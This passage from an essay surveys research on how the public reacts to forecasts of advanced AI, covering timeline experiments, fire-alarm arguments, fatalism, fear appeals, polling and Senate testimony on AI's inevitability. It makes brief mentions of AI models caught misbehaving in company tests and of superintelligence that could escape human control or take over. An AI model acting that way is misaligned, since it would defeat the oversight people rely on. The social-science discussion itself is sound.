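Understanding exponential growth may also matter less than worrying about it. Tranter and Vittert (2020), in *Understanding exponential growth amid pandemic*, surveyed people in Chile, China, Italy and the United States. People who understood exponential growth better were no more likely to keep their distance from others, and Tranter and Vittert point instead to how worried people were. Their survey compared people who already differed in understanding, whereas Lammers and colleagues changed people's understanding and then asked for their opinions. Both results can be right if a short explanation increases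 support for a rule but mathematical skill has little effect on people's own behaviour.

None of these experiments was about AI. A similar exercise might help people see how much can happen in the last two years of a process that doubles annually. But in March 2020 everyone could agree on what to count, and the doubling time was public, whereas people disagree about how to measure progress in AI and whether it will speed up or slow down. The exercise would not help people who reject the trend they are asked to extend.

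### Does an earlier date worry people more?

If AI seems unimportant to people because it is far away, they should take it more seriously when experts say it is close. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this on 2,440 US adults in March 2024. UC Merced, Menon's university, describes the survey experiment in *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three randomly chosen groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to make it possible to replace workers in many jobs, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. One group read that such AI would arrive in 2026, the second in 2030 and the third in 2060. A control group received no date.

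Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's jobs, and said how confident they were. They also rated how worried they were about losing their job and how much they supported policies including limits on automation, money for retraining, and a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.

In the abstract reproduced in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025), Menon and Zhang report that forecasts with shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for any of these three policies. Taken together, the three groups that had read a forecast were more concerned about unemployment caused by technology than the control group, but they wanted the same policies.

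The university's article gives a slightly different impression. It reports that shorter timelines made people a little more anxious about their jobs, and that people who read about rapid progress expected automation somewhat sooner. But it also reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss, the opposite of what you would expect if nearer dates were more frightening.

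That oddity may mean little. One result can fall just above the threshold for significance and another just below it even when they barely differ, so the experiment doesn't show that people find 2060 more worrying than 2030. It makes a large effect of the date unlikely but doesn't rule out a slight one. If the groups were equal, each had 610 people, and comparing two groups of that size will usually detect a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary) but can easily miss a smaller one.

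Menon and Zhang suggest that people found 2060 more credible. Participants in the 2026 group had to believe that machines able to replace teachers and nurses were less than three years away. As of December 2026, schools and hospitals still depend on teachers and nurses, so people who doubted that date showed good judgment. But Menon and Zhang did not test whether credibility explained the result. Researchers could test this by varying who makes the forecast and what evidence comes with it, and asking participants whether they believe it.

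Research on expert disagreement makes disbelief a more plausible explanation. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. Guests who disagreed about human extinction or jobs differed mainly over forecasts and cause and effect, and seldom over present facts. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Podcast guests are not typical of the public, but if other people disagree for similar reasons, a predicted date for the singularity won't persuade them unless they also accept the reasoning behind it.

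People can also believe the forecast and see no need for a new policy. Koçak and colleagues compared OpenAI's Sam Altman with the investor Ray Dalio. Both men expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will go to a few people and whether displaced workers will recover without government help. Someone who expects workers to find new jobs has no reason to support a basic income, whether the change comes in 2030 or 2060. Many participants had probably also heard about AI and jobs long before the survey, so reading one more paragraph about it would add little to what they knew.

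The psychological theory behind the experiment is now in doubt too. Menon and Zhang drew on construal-level theory, according to which people think abstractly about distant things and concretely about near ones. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory on 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions. In a repeat of an earlier experiment about distance in time, the effect was 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original.

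The new effect is very small. If we picked one person at random from the group thinking about the distant future and one from the group thinking about the near future, the first would be the more abstract thinker about 52 percent of the time, which is close to chance. With the original effect, it would be about 74 percent. Calderon and colleagues measured abstract thinking, not worry, but their result removes one reason to expect that moving a date will change how people feel.

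Specialists do revise their views. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and forecasters with strong records. In April and May 2026, both the experts and the forecasters expected AI to have more impact than they had expected nine months earlier. They had followed months of progress, whereas Menon and Zhang's participants had read a short text. The Menon and Zhang experiment might also turn out differently if it were repeated now that more Americans expect AI to eliminate jobs.

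### Near misses and false alarms

People often treat a narrowly avoided disaster as a success rather than a warning. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley showed this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Participants read about a spacecraft mission and rated its manager. They rated the manager about as highly when the mission had escaped a serious problem by luck as when nothing had gone wrong, and much more highly than when the mission had failed. In a separate task, people who knew about earlier near misses were more willing to take a risk.

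A near miss should make people more worried, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a spacecraft design is equally likely to be safe, with a 1 percent chance of disaster on each flight, or dangerous, with a 10 percent chance. One flight without a disaster lowers the probability that the design is dangerous from 50 to 48 percent. Now suppose the engineers discover that a part almost failed on that flight. If this happens on half of a dangerous design's disaster-free flights but only 5 percent of a safe one's, the probability that the design is dangerous rises to 90 percent.

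In later work with Matthew Cronin, Tinsley and Dillon found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen tended to underestimate the danger. People who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more careful.

These studies were about spacecraft and storms, but AI companies face similar events. When a company catches a model misbehaving in a test, it can report that its safeguards worked or that it was lucky to be looking in the right place, and both may be true. People who hear only about the safeguards will probably feel safer than they should, though the spacecraft experiments don't show how large this effect would be for AI.

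False alarms make people complacent in a different way, by teaching them to distrust warnings. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornado casualties across the United States in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). Expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher. This evidence is observational, but it comes from real deaths rather than answers to a questionnaire.

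In a milder case, Grace (2021) recalls fleeing an Oxford dormitory so many times in quick succession that by the last alarm she was hardly worried about fire. She also collected posts from people who were ignoring fire alarms, including one who expected to sit through a real fire because their building's alarm went off so often.

AI has a long record of premature predictions. A reader on the discussion page *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) objected that AI had been "ten years away for much longer than I have been alive". Unlike tornado warnings, each of which concerns a different storm that may pass by, warnings about superintelligence all concern the same event. An early one can therefore be wrong about the date and right about everything else.

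### Getting used to each advance

People quickly stop remarking on things that keep happening. Frances Moore and colleagues, in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies* (2019), examined more than two billion Twitter posts from the United States to see when people talked about the weather. People commented on temperatures that were unusual for the place and time of year, but did so less after several years of similar temperatures. Their idea of normal weather seemed to come from the previous two to eight years. The language of the posts showed that the weather still put people in a bad mood even after they stopped finding it remarkable.

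If people judge AI by a similar baseline, they will soon compare each new system only with other recent ones. Each step may look modest even when the total change over ten years is enormous. Altman expects something like this in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, writing that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes", meaning the least that people will accept. He gives examples but no measurements, and he has an interest in describing the process as gentle because he heads a company that sells AI.

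The history of AI fits this description. According to *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, people have proposed that AGI would be imminent once machines could play chess or Go well, pass a Turing test (in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation), create art or drive cars. Machines can now do all of these, but people never widely agreed that any of them was the sign to watch for. Another proposed sign was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard AI systems reached in 2025.

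Getting used to these achievements was partly sensible. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, points out that the first impressive tasks machines master tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. He argues that when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, people mostly learned that a machine can play chess without methods that carry over to other problems. People who were unimpressed in 1997 were therefore roughly right. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo's later victories at Go were more significant, because the program used more general methods. When an achievement is new, though, it is hard to tell whether its methods will carry over to other problems.

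People may also underestimate change because they see the present as the point where it ends. For *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed over the past decade, or would change over the next. Young, middle-aged and older people all thought they had changed a lot but would change relatively little from now on. They would have predicted more change if they had assumed they would keep changing at the same rate. The questions were about the participants themselves, so applying the result to technology is a guess.

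### Waiting for someone else to react

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in questionnaires in a small room, then let in smoke through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke. Only 10 percent did so when they sat with two actors who ignored it. In five of eight groups of three ordinary students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

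If three students each had an independent 75 percent chance of responding, at least one would respond in 98 percent of groups (1 − 0.25³). In fact, someone responded in only three of the eight groups, or 38 percent. Eight groups is a small sample, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce a gap this wide.

The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which people hide their own doubts but assume that others who look calm are calm. Psychologists disagree about how much embarrassment contributes to it. Grace writes that Darley and Latané preferred a version in which people don't realize the smoke might be dangerous because the others look relaxed. Yudkowsky thinks people suspect danger but are afraid of looking foolish. If he is right, showing people that it is acceptable to react will help more than giving them more evidence of danger.

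Other people don't always discourage action. In a study of video recordings of real public conflicts in three places, described in an episode of the podcast Skeptoid, at least one bystander intervened about 90 percent of the time, and intervention was most likely when the most bystanders were present. But a fight is much easier to recognise than a little smoke, and AI is more like the smoke, because even experts disagree about what they are seeing.

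### The fire alarm argument

Yudkowsky uses the experiment to explain what a fire alarm does. An alarm is often weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. But everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. He argues that no event will ever do this for AGI. His reasons are roughly these:

- Every achievement will be open to dispute, because critics can always reply that the task was easier than people thought.
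- Experts may not see a breakthrough coming. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother achieved it. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one.
- Prominent researchers say they will believe AGI is close when they can see how to build it, when their work stops feeling difficult, or when a machine's conversation impresses them. By then, Yudkowsky thinks, it will be too late to prepare.

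He also recalls asking a panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, only two answered. If they couldn't say what was impossible in two years, he argues, they had little basis for confidence about the next few decades.

Grace agrees that fear of embarrassment makes people too slow to react, but doubts that fire alarms solve the problem even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a person surrounded by actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, and left readily when a person in an official-looking vest told them to go. She thinks alarms work partly by waking people up, and partly because a school or employer has decided beforehand that everyone must leave.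 Much of this evidence is films and anecdotes, which show that people sometimes ignore alarms but can't show how often they do.

She expects concern about AI to grow gradually, as evidence builds and a few people accept the embarrassment of speaking first. She believes people came to act on other dangers this way. A few scientists worried about recombinant DNA before researchers agreed on precautions at a conference, and others opposed them until the end. Concern about the ozone layer also began with small groups, before a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences supported their hypothesis and countries began to ban the chemicals responsible.

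A reader commenting on Grace's essay, *Beyond fire alarms*, replied that even if most dangers rarely come with alarms, the lack of one can still be very bad. Grace's examples can't settle this, because they are mostly dangers that people eventually noticed. Gradual concern may catch up with a danger that grows slowly, but an intelligence explosion might leave too little time for that.

Events since 2021 support Grace's account of how concern spreads. Most Americans now worry about AI, and no single event persuaded them. The release of ChatGPT brought AI wide attention, but concern kept rising for years afterwards. Speaking up is also much less embarrassing than it was in 2017, now that more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies have publicly asked for help preparing to slow down.

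Yudkowsky wrote that it might become socially acceptable to say AGI was perhaps ten years away only when the signs were blatant, "very soon before the end". By 2026, forecasters were openly predicting superhuman AI researchers within a year or two. Either he overestimated how long people would stay silent, or AGI is close. It will be hard to tell which until AGI arrives or fails to arrive for many years.

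His narrower claim has held up well. Machines have passed one proposed milestone after another, but people still don't agree that any of them means AGI is imminent. Even direct warnings from company leaders have not served as an alarm. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, which describes these warnings, argues that the real political backlash has not yet begun.

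The smoke experiment explains less of this now than it would have in 2017. Latané and Darley's students could believe that nobody else was worried, but anyone who reads the news in 2026 can learn that most people are worried about AI. Researchers could check whether people have realized this by asking them how worried they think others are, and then telling some of them the true figure. The students also had an obvious way to respond, which was to leave and report the smoke. People who worry about AI have no such obvious step, and they disagree about whether to slow it down, stop it or leave it alone.

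## Does hearing that something cannot be stopped make people give up?

Chrysippus showed that even if an event is certain, that is no reason to do nothing about it, but some people probably give up anyway. In experiments, however, people who expected something unwelcome often came to dislike it less, or resisted it. Surveys link fatalism to inaction on climate change, but they can't show which causes the other. No published experiment appears to have tested what people do when they hear that AI is inevitable.

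Someone who hears that nothing can prevent superintelligence could respond in at least four ways. Each would change their answers to a pollster differently.

| Response | Approval of superintelligence | Support for a ban | Interest in preparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up | No change | Falls | Falls |
| Coming to like it | Rises | Falls | Could rise or fall |
| Resisting | Falls | Rises | Could rise or fall |
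| Preparing | No change | Falls | Rises |

Support for a ban falls in three of the four rows. A pollster who asked only about a ban could not distinguish people who had given up from people who thought a ban was hopeless and were campaigning for safety tests instead.

### Coming to like what is expected

People tend to expect what they want. Before the 1980 US presidential election, for example, voters' preference for Ronald Reagan or Jimmy Carter correlated at about 0.5 with their expectation that he would win. This could be wishful thinking, but it could also be rationalisation, in which people come to want what they expect. To tell the two apart, researchers have to change what people expect and see whether what they want changes too.

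In the week before the November 2000 election, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, surveyed 288 people at San Francisco airport, in a shopping mall and on the Stanford campus. Each person read one of five forecasts, ranging from a 51–43 win for Al Gore to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush, from experts who had supposedly predicted the last four elections to within 1 percent. Participants then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be for them, on a scale from 1 to 9.

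Republicans liked Bush more when the forecast favoured him, and they also liked Gore more when it favoured Gore. Democrats liked Gore less when he seemed likely to lose. They also liked Bush slightly more when he seemed likely to win, but the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.07, meaning a trend at least this strong would arise about 7 percent of the time if the forecasts had no effect). People who supported neither party did not change their ratings, though they should have been the easiest to sway if people had simply followed the crowd.

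In the second study, Kay and colleagues told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees put the chance of a change in tuition fees over the next three years at 20, 50 or 80 percent. Some students read about a very large increase or decrease, and others about a small one. Students who read about a very large increase minded it less when it was more likely, and those who read about a very large decrease wanted it less when it was less likely. The likelihood of a small change made no difference to how students felt about it.

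The students found a large fee increase less undesirable when it seemed probable, though they still did not like it. They had read only one sentence about the increase, so a bigger shift may be too much to expect. They also may not have fully believed that sentence. In a separate group, students who read that the chance of a change was 20 percent rated its likelihood at 4.3 on a nine-point scale, and those who read 80 percent rated it at 6.0.

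Kay and colleagues' results suggest that people who think superintelligence is likely will gradually find it more acceptable, but only if they think it matters to them. Someone who expects it in sixty years may have no more reason to rationalise it than an uncommitted voter had to rationalise a Bush presidency.

### Certain or merely likely

A message can also make people more determined to resist. Psychologists call this reactance. People value a freedom more when someone threatens to take it away. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, suggested that people rationalise a restriction if it is certain to happen and resist it if it might not.

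They first tested this on 76 students. Everyone read that experts thought lower speed limits would make cities safer. One group also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely come into effect. Another group read that it would come into effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with students who had read only the experts' opinion, those who thought the law was certain supported lower limits more, and those who thought it was only probable supported them less. Both effects came from frequent drivers, while students who seldom drove hardly reacted.

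A law facing a vote may sound more controversial, and so less sensible, than one already settled. To rule this out as an explanation, Laurin and colleagues ran a second study with 258 Americans, who read about a ban on using a phone while driving. Half read that the ban was in the United States, and the other half read that it was in India.

| What people read about a US ban | How much they valued using a phone while driving, compared with people who read of no ban |
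|---|---|
| It will definitely take effect | Less |
| It will very probably take effect | More |
| It will probably take effect | More |

Americans who read about India did not show this pattern, although they had the same clues about how controversial the ban was.

These results conflict with the earlier ones. Kay and colleagues' students found a large fee increase more acceptable as its likelihood rose from 20 to 80 percent. Laurin and colleagues' drivers resisted a very likely ban as much as a somewhat likely one, and their attitudes reversed only when the ban was certain. The difference may be that the ban takes away a freedom, while higher fees take away money. It could also be chance, because the groups were small, with about 25 people each in the speed-limit study and 32 in the study of phones. Two of the important comparisons in the speed-limit study were close to the usual threshold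 for significance, one on each side of it.

If Laurin and colleagues are right, telling people that superintelligence is inevitable could encourage them to accept it, while telling them that it is very likely could encourage them to resist it. Vinge presents the singularity as inevitable when he claims that it will happen if it can. Most forecasts by people who want a slowdown are only claims that superintelligence is very likely, since they predict what will happen if nobody intervenes.

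Superintelligence may also be too frightening to rationalise. Laurin and colleagues warn that people might not accept a restriction that was too sudden or abhorrent, even if it was certain, such as a government announcing that it will arrange all marriages. A machine that might take over or kill everyone is even less like a lower speed limit than arranged marriages are. People who expect superintelligence to cure diseases and do dull jobs would find it much easier to accept.

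### After the event

People seem to rationalise more once a change has happened. Laurin's *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) describes three field studies that compared opinions just before and just after a change. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* explains how she carried them out.

- San Francisco banned the sale of plastic water bottles. People who answered a survey on the Tuesday after the ban began were more favourable to it than those who had answered on the Tuesday before.
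- Ontario banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. Smokers estimated how much of their smoking they did in such places. When they answered again after the ban had started, they gave lower estimates for their past smoking there. Smokers whose second survey came just before the ban did not change their answers.
- Donald Trump became president in January 2017. Laurin surveyed Americans twice before the inauguration and once in the three days after it. Their attitudes to his presidency improved once he took office, even among people who had wanted someone else and people who thought he had performed badly at the inauguration.

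The San Francisco study compared separate groups of people, who may have differed in other ways. The Trump study is stronger because it followed the same people and Laurin had registered her plan in advance. It still can't completely separate the effect of the inauguration from the effect of the news coverage around it.

Laurin concludes that polls taken before a new policy will overestimate the opposition it eventually meets. This could also be true of the polls in which most Americans reject a world without work or a world run by superintelligent AI, because some of them might defend such a world soon after they started living in it.

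Americans, however, have become more worried about AI since 2022, even as it went from something most people had only read about to something they use at work and at school. Perhaps rationalisation did occur but bad experiences and bad news outweighed it. People who watch AI improve month by month may also never feel that the matter is settled, whereas Laurin measured opinions within days of a clear change, such as an inauguration.

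### Fatalists who do less

Climate change offers the most evidence on whether people give up, because pollsters have asked about it in many countries. *Unstoppable climate change?* (Mayer and Smith, 2019) analysed two international surveys of more than 50,000 people in 48 countries. People were more likely to have changed their behaviour and to be willing to pay to address climate change if they saw it as a danger, and less likely if they believed it was unstoppable. Believing it was unstoppable also altered the relationship between seeing the danger and acting on it, so Mayer and Smith suspect that fatalism holds back even people who are concerned.

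Most people are not climate fatalists. Ipsos' *Climate fatalism grips young people worldwide*, a survey of 20,000 people in 27 countries, found that a fifth of those under 35 thought it was too late to fix climate change. The other four-fifths did not say so, despite having heard alarming forecasts for most of their lives.

Mayer and Smith advise people who communicate about climate change to describe it as difficult but solvable. This is good advice if fatalism causes inaction. But people who don't want to pay for climate action may also adopt fatalism as an excuse, and a survey taken at one time can produce the same results in both cases.

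Suppose that half of 1,000 people are willing to pay to limit climate change, and that fatalism has no effect on willingness. Suppose also that 30 percent of the unwilling excuse themselves by saying that climate change is unstoppable, while 10 percent of the willing sincerely believe it. There are then 200 fatalists, of whom 50, or 25 percent, are willing to pay. Among the other 800 people, 450, or 56 percent, are willing. Fatalists are less than half as likely as everyone else to be willing to pay, yet persuading them that the problem is solvable would not raise any more money.

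A third factor could also produce both answers. Someone who thinks all governments are corrupt may doubt that anybody will stop climate change and also refuse to pay a climate tax. Researchers can adjust statistically for the factors they have measured, but they can rarely measure them all. A better method is to follow the same people over several years to see whether fatalism or inaction comes first. The best method is to change the beliefs of some people, chosen at random.

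### Wanting control without expecting it

People feel a different kind of resignation about online privacy. *The Corporate Cultivation of Digital Resignation* (2019), by Nora Draper and Joseph Turow, describes people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. Draper and Turow call this digital resignation and consider it reasonable. A person who wanted to escape tracking would have to read hundreds of privacy policies and give up services that their friends, school or employer expect them to use, and would probably still fail. Draper and Turow argue that companies encourage this feeling by making their practices hard to understand.

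An earlier survey by Turow, Michael Hennessy and Draper, *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), measured how common it was among 1,506 American adults. Eighty-four percent said they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online, 65 percent said they had come to accept that they had little control, and 58 percent said both.

People who accepted their lack of control had given up trying, but about 89 percent of them (58 out of 65) still wanted what they could not have, compared with about 74 percent of everyone else (26 out of 35). This is hard to explain as rationalisation, which should have made these people want it less.

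People who knew more about what marketers do with personal data were more likely to trade their data for discounts. This is again a correlation, but it counts against the simple idea that people fail to act because they don't understand.

People can be fatalistic about their own efforts and still want the law to protect them. In Pew's *How Americans View Data Privacy* (2023), 61 percent doubted that anything they did would make much difference to their privacy, and 72 percent wanted more government regulation of what companies do with personal data, so at least 33 percent must have held both views. This matters for AI because hardly anyone can do much about it alone.

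### Fear and having something to do

Warnings about superintelligence are often frightening, so their effect may depend on how people handle fear. The communication researcher Kim Witte (1992) set out an influential theory of this in *Putting the Fear Back Into Fear Appeals*. She called it the extended parallel process model, and it works as follows:

1. A person hears about a danger and judges how serious it is and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems trivial, they ignore the message.
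2. If the threat seems large, they become afraid, and the fear makes them consider what they could do. They judge whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).
3. If they are confident enough about both, they try to control the danger by taking the action.
4. If they are not, they try to control the fear instead. They avoid the subject, deny the danger or decide that the speaker is manipulating them.

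The model is called "parallel" because people can try to reduce either the danger or their fear of it. Which they choose depends on how their sense of efficacy compares with their sense of threat. Witte and her colleagues later turned this into a questionnaire score, which is perceived efficacy minus perceived threat, with both on the same scale. Someone with a threat rating of 1 and an efficacy rating of 1.5 scores 0.5 and is expected to act. If a more frightening message raises the threat rating to 2 without changing the efficacy rating, the score falls to −0.5 and the person is expected to start avoiding the subject.

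According to this theory, the claim that the singularity is inevitable would be a particularly bad message, because it describes an enormous threat and adds that no attempt to prevent it can work. The theory predicts that listeners will change the subject or call the speaker a crank, and that a more frightening message will make them more likely to do so. A speaker could avoid the problem by giving people something useful to do, such as supporting safety tests or preparing for unemployment.

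Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) tested this prediction and others in *Appealing to Fear*, a meta-analysis of 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 people. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person who had received such a message would be more persuaded than a randomly chosen person from a comparison group about 58 percent of the time.

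Frightening messages had an average effect of 0.43 when they also told people they could do something effective, and 0.21 when they didn't. Both Witte and Tannenbaum would therefore advise a speaker to include such a statement. Witte's model predicts that a very frightening message without one will backfire, but Tannenbaum and colleagues found that such messages still helped a little, and they found no circumstances in which frightening people made things worse.

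Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok reached a conclusion closer to Witte's in *Threatening Communication* (2013), finding that a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. They included only experiments that had varied both threat and efficacy and had measured what people did. This is a stricter test, but it leaves far fewer studies, so the result is less precise. Tannenbaum and colleagues included many more people, but partly by counting attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour.

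Neither analysis quite covers the inevitability claim. The average effect of 0.21 came from messages that did not mention efficacy, and it may not apply to the claim that nothing can stop superintelligence, which tells listeners that prevention will fail. A leaflet about lung cancer that does not mention ways to stop smoking still leaves readers free to think of some, and most smokers already know that people can quit. Most of the research also concerned health, where people can protect themselves without persuading a government to act.

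### Expecting superhuman AI and still objecting

Expecting superhuman AI does not seem to make people accept it. In a survey that Bryson Gillette conducted for the Future of Life Institute in autumn 2025, the people who expected it objected to it most. Overall, 67 percent of American adults thought superhuman AI would be developed, and 23 percent thought something would prevent it. But 30 percent wanted it never to be developed, and enough others wanted it developed only after someone had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe to bring the total to 64 percent.

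At least 31 percent must therefore have both expected superhuman AI and rejected the way companies are developing it, since 67 and 64 percent add up to 31 more than 100. The real share is probably higher, because the people who knew most about what AI can do now were the most likely both to expect superhuman AI and to object to how companies are developing it.

| Score on the test of AI's abilities | Expect superhuman AI to be developed | Want it never, or only once proven safe |
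|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 72% |
| Moderate | 66% | 64% |
| Low | 54% | 49% |

This is also a correlation. Knowledge might raise both numbers while expectation by itself makes people slightly more accepting. But any such effect was too weak to produce widespread acceptance.

Half of respondents also expected companies to use minimal safeguards when developing expert-level AI, which performs as well as skilled humans. Respondents nevertheless wanted strict rules. When asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, they most often chose international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with the companies developing it in fourth place.

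Bryson Gillette refers to the "perceived inevitability" of advanced AI, but the survey asked what people thought would happen, not whether it could be prevented. Someone can predict that a neighbour will drive home drunk and still believe that taking the car keys would prevent it. Many of the 67 percent may be cynical about politics and think that governments could stop superhuman AI but won't.

There is one sign of the combination that worried Witte, strong fear and low efficacy. When asked whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety, one in five adults said no one, as did 30 percent of those very concerned about AI's long-term impact. Trust in advisers is only a rough measure of efficacy, but a frightened person who trusts nobody's advice will find it harder to think of anything worth doing.

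### Experiments on AI that come close

Several experiments have varied how writers describe AI, but they did not isolate the effect of describing it as inevitable. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) compared articles that described AI in human terms with articles that did not, and also included a set of articles about large-scale risks. Menon and Zhang varied the date given for when AI would be able to replace workers.

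The closest evidence is an experiment in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz, 2020). The researchers asked roughly 500 Americans with management experience whether imaginary companies should use AI for hiring and for lending. In both cases the AI treated men and women differently. Before the second case, a third of the managers read an article arguing that nobody can fully remove bias from AI, a view the researchers called "AI fatalism". Another third read that algorithms can be less biased than people, and the rest read nothing.

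The fatalistic article made managers less willing to adopt the AI, by 0.28 standard deviations on one measure. They also thought lawsuits were more likely. They avoided the technology rather than accept a problem they had read was unavoidable, because they could still leave the decision to human staff. Someone who believes the singularity is inevitable has no comparable way to avoid it.

The managers may also have rejected part of the message. The article did not make them clearly more pessimistic about whether six months of engineering could improve the AI, and on some measures they were slightly more hopeful. Reading that something is hopeless does not necessarily make people believe it, so any experiment on fatalism has to check what its participants believe afterwards.

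People can also move away from fatalism. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that some participants in focus groups and interviews began by arguing that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. After reading a definition of AI as a computer program that finds patterns in data and "isn't aware or conscious like humans are", they talked about it as a technology that humans can control.

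The focus groups had only 36 members and no comparison group, so some participants may have been agreeing with whatever the researchers showed them. The message is also flawed, because a system need not be conscious to escape human control. Participants may have felt more in control because they had stopped worrying about a danger that the definition does not rule out. That would replace fatalism with a complacent belief that no action is needed.

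### An experiment on inevitability

Researchers could test this directly by giving everyone the same description of superintelligence, including its date and its possible benefits and dangers, and varying only the next sentence. One group would read that superintelligence will certainly come and no government can prevent it. A second would read that it will probably come but governments could prevent it, and a third would read no such sentence. Respected people hold each of the first two views, so researchers could attribute each to some experts without deceiving anyone.

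Half of each group would then read a paragraph about ways to make the arrival of superintelligence go better even if nobody can prevent it, such as safety tests, protection against theft and support for people who lose their jobs. This would show whether people give up because the event is certain or because they can't think of anything to do.

Researchers would first check whether participants believed what they had read. They would then separately measure approval of superintelligence, support for a ban and support for preparation. They could adapt questions from the FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), such as how strongly people agree that "we, as a society, can reduce bias in AI". Participants should also have a chance to act, such as by writing to a legislator or donating part of their payment, because people often say they will act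 and then don't.

The theories predict different results:

- If certainty itself makes people give up, those who read the first sentence will do less of everything, even after reading about useful preparations.
- If Witte is right, they will do less only when they have not read about preparations.
- If Laurin and colleagues are right, the first sentence will increase approval of superintelligence and the second will reduce it.
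- If people respond sensibly, the first sentence will reduce support for a ban but not for preparation.

The effects would probably be small, so the experiment would need many participants. About 1,570 people would have to read each sentence, or 4,700 in all, to give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between the effects of two of the sentences. That is nearly twice as many people as Menon and Zhang surveyed. Testing whether the paragraph on preparation changes the effect of a sentence by that much would take about four times as many participants as the 4,700.

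Even this experiment would measure only the effect of reading one sentence once on people who may have heard for years that nobody can stop AI. Researchers could partly address this by asking participants beforehand how often they had heard the claim, repeating the message over several weeks and interviewing everyone again a few months later.

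## Who tells the public and lawmakers that AI cannot be stopped?

At US Senate subcommittee hearings in 2023, an executive of the chip company Nvidia and a Democratic senator compared AI to a genie that has left its bottle. The subcommittee's chairman said that a pause in AI development was not going to happen. By late 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies were asking for a slower pace, and President Trump was refusing. Even these executives mostly say that nobody can or should stop developing AI.

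### Six Senate hearings

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. She sorted passages by theme and found three beliefs that industry witnesses kept expressing and senators kept accepting: AI will bring enormous benefits, it is inevitable, and its development by American companies serves American values.

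William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the third hearing that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", since anyone can get the algorithms and send the software anywhere in the world. He was right about software, but training the most powerful models also takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which nobody can send over the internet. Nvidia makes those chips, and the US government restricts their export.

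OpenAI's Sam Altman was less direct. At the first hearing, in May 2023, he contrasted giving people and institutions time to learn to deal with the technology with building "a super powerful AI system in secret" and releasing it all at once. Leach calls this a false choice, because OpenAI builds the system in both cases. She concedes that Altman never said AI was inevitable. He may only have been defending gradual release, which is sensible to discuss even with people who don't want anyone to build such systems.

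At the same hearing, Senator Cory Booker said there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle". Two of the three witnesses at the second hearing, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, were among the experts who had signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, said of the pause, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared AI to a gold rush with few law enforcers around. Yet he also thought that superhuman AI might be only "a couple of years away".

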